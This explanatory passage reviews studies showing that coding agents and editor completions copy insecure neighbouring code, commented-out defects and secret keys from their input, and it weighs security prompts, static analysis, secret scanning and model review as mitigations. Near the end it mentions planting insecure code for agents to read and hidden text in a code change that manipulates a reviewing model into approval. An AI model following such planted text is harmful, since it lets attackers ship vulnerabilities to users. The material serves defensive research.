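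Not all the benchmark failures come from training. Wu and colleagues gave the agents the vulnerable version of each project with some code removed, so the remaining code could also mislead them. Other failures came from missing information, and the agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, such as who may see a record.

### Flaws repeated from the input

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tests whether current agents repeat flaws from neighbouring code. The researchers chose 20 places in five open-source C and C++ projects where the code had once had a memory error, such as writing past the end of an array. They removed the code and described its purpose without mentioning the error. Each project also had similar code elsewhere, so they prepared two copies of the repository, one where the similar code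 included the necessary safety checks and one where it didn't. After an agent had filled the gap, they built the program and ran an input known to trigger the original error.

One task came from OpenSC, a set of programs for smart cards. GPT-5.6 Sol had to write code that adds an identifier to a file path, and it read a neighbouring file that does something similar. The agent checked that the path would fit if the code in that file did so. When that code had no check, the agent left it out too, and the test input triggered the error.

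All five agents wrote secure code less often when similar code in the project was insecure than when it was secure. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. A program counted as secure if it built and survived the one test input, so the absolute scores may be too high. The experiment also didn't include a version of the project without similar code, so it can't separate the harm done by insecure code from the help given by secure code.

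These projects are public, so the agents may have been trained on the original code. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering it in 64% of its reasoning records. But recall can't explain the difference between the two conditions, because both used the same task and model.

In a second experiment, agents wrote a new web application beside finished ones that it didn't depend on. Compared with a version with no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect was probably smaller than in the first experiment because the agents could do the task without reading the other applications. Neighbours whose weaknesses couldn't apply to the new application made little consistent difference, so seeing insecure code didn't make the agents careless in general.

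For 74 tasks, Yu and colleagues gave models the project's relevant safety code, then inserted one real example of the flaw that the safety code guards against. The share of programs that worked but were exploitable rose by 6.3 percentage points, even though the safety code was still there. Unrelated code of the same length, inserted in the same place, raised the share by only 0.6 points.

Code that programmers have disabled by turning it into a comment can also lead a model to reproduce defects. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, took 1,000 Python files with a defect, removed the defective lines and put them back as a comment near the gap. Copilot and the editor Cursor then filled the gap. In the worst case, the number of outputs with the original defect rose from 416 to 658. Most of the defects were maintenance or quality problems, and about a fifth were security vulnerabilities.

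When Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of each comment, the defects were still more common than with no comment, so the tools weren't just copying the text. But for Copilot with GPT-4o, the average increase in defects fell from 22.5% to 9.6%, which suggests that having the complete text to copy made a difference. Cursor showed no consistent change.

A model can also reproduce a known bug that is missing from its input. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models code from Defects4J that stopped just before a line that had once contained a bug. The models wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones, roughly 150 of each per model, and 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug. In one case GPT-3.5 set `iterator2` from `p1` instead of `p2`, as the original programmer had done. The model may have recalled the old file or copied `p1`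 from the nearby code for the first iterator, which may be how the programmer made the mistake. The study doesn't separate these explanations. It also judged each line by its similarity to the buggy and fixed versions instead of running it.

An attacker could exploit this by placing insecure code where an agent will read it. Sun and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks from their study but note that such attacks would rely on the same tendency.

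### Keys and passwords from the input

The source of a secret is easier to identify than the source of a joined query. A model could hardly guess a long random key, so if one from the input reappears in the output, the model almost certainly copied it.

Some code editors now predict a programmer's next change, which may be in a different file, and apply it when the programmer presses Tab. They give a model the current code, recently opened files and recent edits. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who briefly opened a settings file containing a secret key and later saw the editor suggest the key in plain text. Adding the file to the editor's ignore list didn't help, because the list didn't apply to recently viewed files.

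The researchers built ten test cases for each kind of risk. They ran each case ten times on Zeta, the open model behind the editor Zed, and once in each of four editors (Cursor, Copilot, Trae and Zed):

| What the input contained | Unsafe suggestion | Zeta | Average of four editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key in a recently viewed file | Put the key in the code | 70% | 77.5% |
| A password that the programmer typed and then deleted | Put the password back | 100% | 90% |
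| A new line that logs a harmless variable | Log a sensitive variable too | 82% | 87.5% |
| Joined SQL strings in recent edits | Join strings where the current code uses safe queries | 33% | 55% |

Lyu and colleagues designed these cases to provoke unsafe suggestions, so the percentages don't measure how often leaks happen in ordinary work. Each editor's average also covers only 40 suggestions. In their survey of 269 developers, 62.4% said they had seen an editor suggest test data, such as fixed keys, for production code. Only 12.3% said they specifically checked the security of suggestions.

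Secrets can also enter the input through program output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. It found 1,371 accidental leaks in 437 skills, and 73.5% of them involved console messages, debugging output or responses from other services. Agent software captures this output and passes it to the model. If a script prints a key during debugging, the key becomes part of the model's input, and someone who can question the agent may be able to extract it.

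Secrets also end up in published code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that about 3.2% of the public commits (saved sets of changes) made with Claude Code in 2025 contained a secret. The rate for public commits overall was 1.5%, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). The comparison doesn't adjust for the kind of project or the programmer's experience, and it can't show whether the agent copied a key from its input or the programmer typed it in.

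### Better copying preserves flaws too

Strong models can already copy random keys almost perfectly. This helps a programmer who is moving a settings file, but it also lets a model put a working key into a file that the programmer is about to publish. Similarly, a model that reliably repeats a project's variable names and query style will write code that fits the project and will also reproduce any SQL injection vulnerability in those queries. In older program repair networks, a strong tendency to copy also pushed the unchanged buggy method towards the top of the list of candidate fixes.

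Copying can make code safer when the neighbouring code is good. Yu and colleagues give the example of an image library whose GIF reader crashed on an image with zero width, while other readers in the library rejected such images. GPT-5.4 wrote the flaw in every run when its input contained none of those checks. When the input included the check from another format's reader, the model reproduced it and its code was secure in every run.

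Giving a model more of the repository doesn't solve the problem, because the added code includes both secure and insecure examples. For one search method, Yu and colleagues found that the share of secure results rose from 13.5% with no extra code to 16.6% with 8,000 tokens of it, then fell to 14.6% with 32,000. The share of inputs containing an insecure example rose from 41% at 8,000 tokens to 90% at 32,000. Agents that did their own searching saw the relevant safety code in only 27% to 36% of runs. Most of their searches were about the feature they had to build, and 9% used security terms.

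Sun and colleagues tested whether instructions could make agents more selective. When they told agents to follow the repository's style, insecure neighbouring code did more harm and secure neighbouring code did more good. For GLM 5.3, the loss from insecure neighbouring applications doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. Telling agents to avoid introducing bugs weakened both effects compared with the style instruction. This warning seems to have made agents rely less on all neighbouring code, without helping them tell safe code from unsafe code.

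### What security instructions achieve

A general reminder to follow good security practice helped more. In the C and C++ tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's secure rate from 91% to 100% when the neighbouring code was secure and from 42% to 68% when it was insecure, which still left a gap of 32 points. Across all five agents, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained with either the reminder or the warning about copying bugs.

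Other studies found weaker results. Yu and colleagues found that a reminder raised secure results by 1.3 points but lowered working results by 1.8, partly because some programs started to reject valid input. Zhao and colleagues added hints about the vulnerability to their feature requests but report that this didn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues told the tools not to refer to the commented-out code, which reduced defects by at most 21.84%. *PRECEPT* (2026) found that agents often reintroduce a type of vulnerability they fixed in an earlier session, and that neither stored notes nor published secure-coding principles reliably prevent this.

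Showing the model the project's own safety code worked better than a reminder. When Yu and colleagues supplied relevant code that experts had selected by hand, the share of secure results rose from 12.6% to 24.8%. An automatic method that traces untrusted data through the program reached 18.1%.

One of their cases shows why the rate stayed low even with the right code. In OpenEMR, a medical records system, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record. The permission that should have been required appeared only in another page's code. None of 18 attempts was secure without that code. With it, 12 were secure, but four others checked the permission only after the program had processed the request.

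### Static analysis and secret scanning

Static analysis should catch the joined query in `find_invoice`, because the value passes directly from the function's argument into the database command. A missing permission check is harder to detect, since there may be no suspicious line.

Yu and colleagues compared static analysis with real attacks on 28,984 working programs. The analysers missed 40% of the programs that the attacks broke and flagged 27% of the rest, though some of those flagged may have had flaws that the attacks didn't reach. About 87% of the warnings matched a successful attack, but this share was high partly because roughly three-quarters of the programs were exploitable. If only 12% had been exploitable, the same error rates would make fewer than one warning in four correct, assuming every warning about a program that the attacks didn't break was a false alarm.

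An analyser's overall totals can hide its errors on individual pieces of code. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed 1,080 pieces of generated code and judged 61% secure. The analyser Semgrep classed 60% as secure, close to the reviewers' total, but was right about only 65% of the individual pieces. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, classed 80% as secure and was right about 61%. In *Broken by Default* (2026), CodeQL found none of 90 vulnerabilities that a theorem prover had shown to be real.

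Analysers may be more useful while the model is still writing. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested a system that runs an analyser after every generated line and gives the model any warnings. Rules with a local fix benefited most. The joined query should fall in this group, because fixing it changes only one line.

Secret scanners search files and commits for text that looks like a key or password, and they can stop a commit before anyone publishes it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that scanners examine stored files, while an agent may reveal a secret in temporary output that nobody saves. It also says that benchmarks for measuring leaks under realistic conditions are lacking, so there is no good estimate of how many agent leaks scanning prevents.

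Finding a leaked secret doesn't help unless someone revokes it. GitGuardian retested keys and passwords that had been valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage, and blocking an agent from reading a key prevents it from copying that key.

### Review by a second model

Models are better at finding these flaws than at avoiding them. Sun and colleagues showed three agents vulnerable C and C++ code that the agents had just written and asked, "Does it contain any bugs?" The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar insecure code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of their answers. These explanations may not reflect the real cause, but they agree with the experiment.

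The agents rarely raised the problem without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in its final message in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did. *Broken by Default* gave models 89 of their own vulnerable programs to review, and they missed 21.3%. All the code in these two tests was vulnerable, so the results don't show how often the models would wrongly flag safe code.

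Reviewing someone else's change is a more realistic test. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 code changes that had each introduced a flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's security-review tool, found 126 of the flaws (47.5%). At least one agent found the flaw in 242 cases (91.3%), so different agents often caught different flaws. A team would have to run all the agents and sort through all their warnings to match that figure.

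A model may be a poor reviewer of its own code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that models from the same family may overlook the flaws they tend to write, and recommends using several reviewers based on different models. It also warns that text hidden in a code change could manipulate a reviewing model into approving the change.
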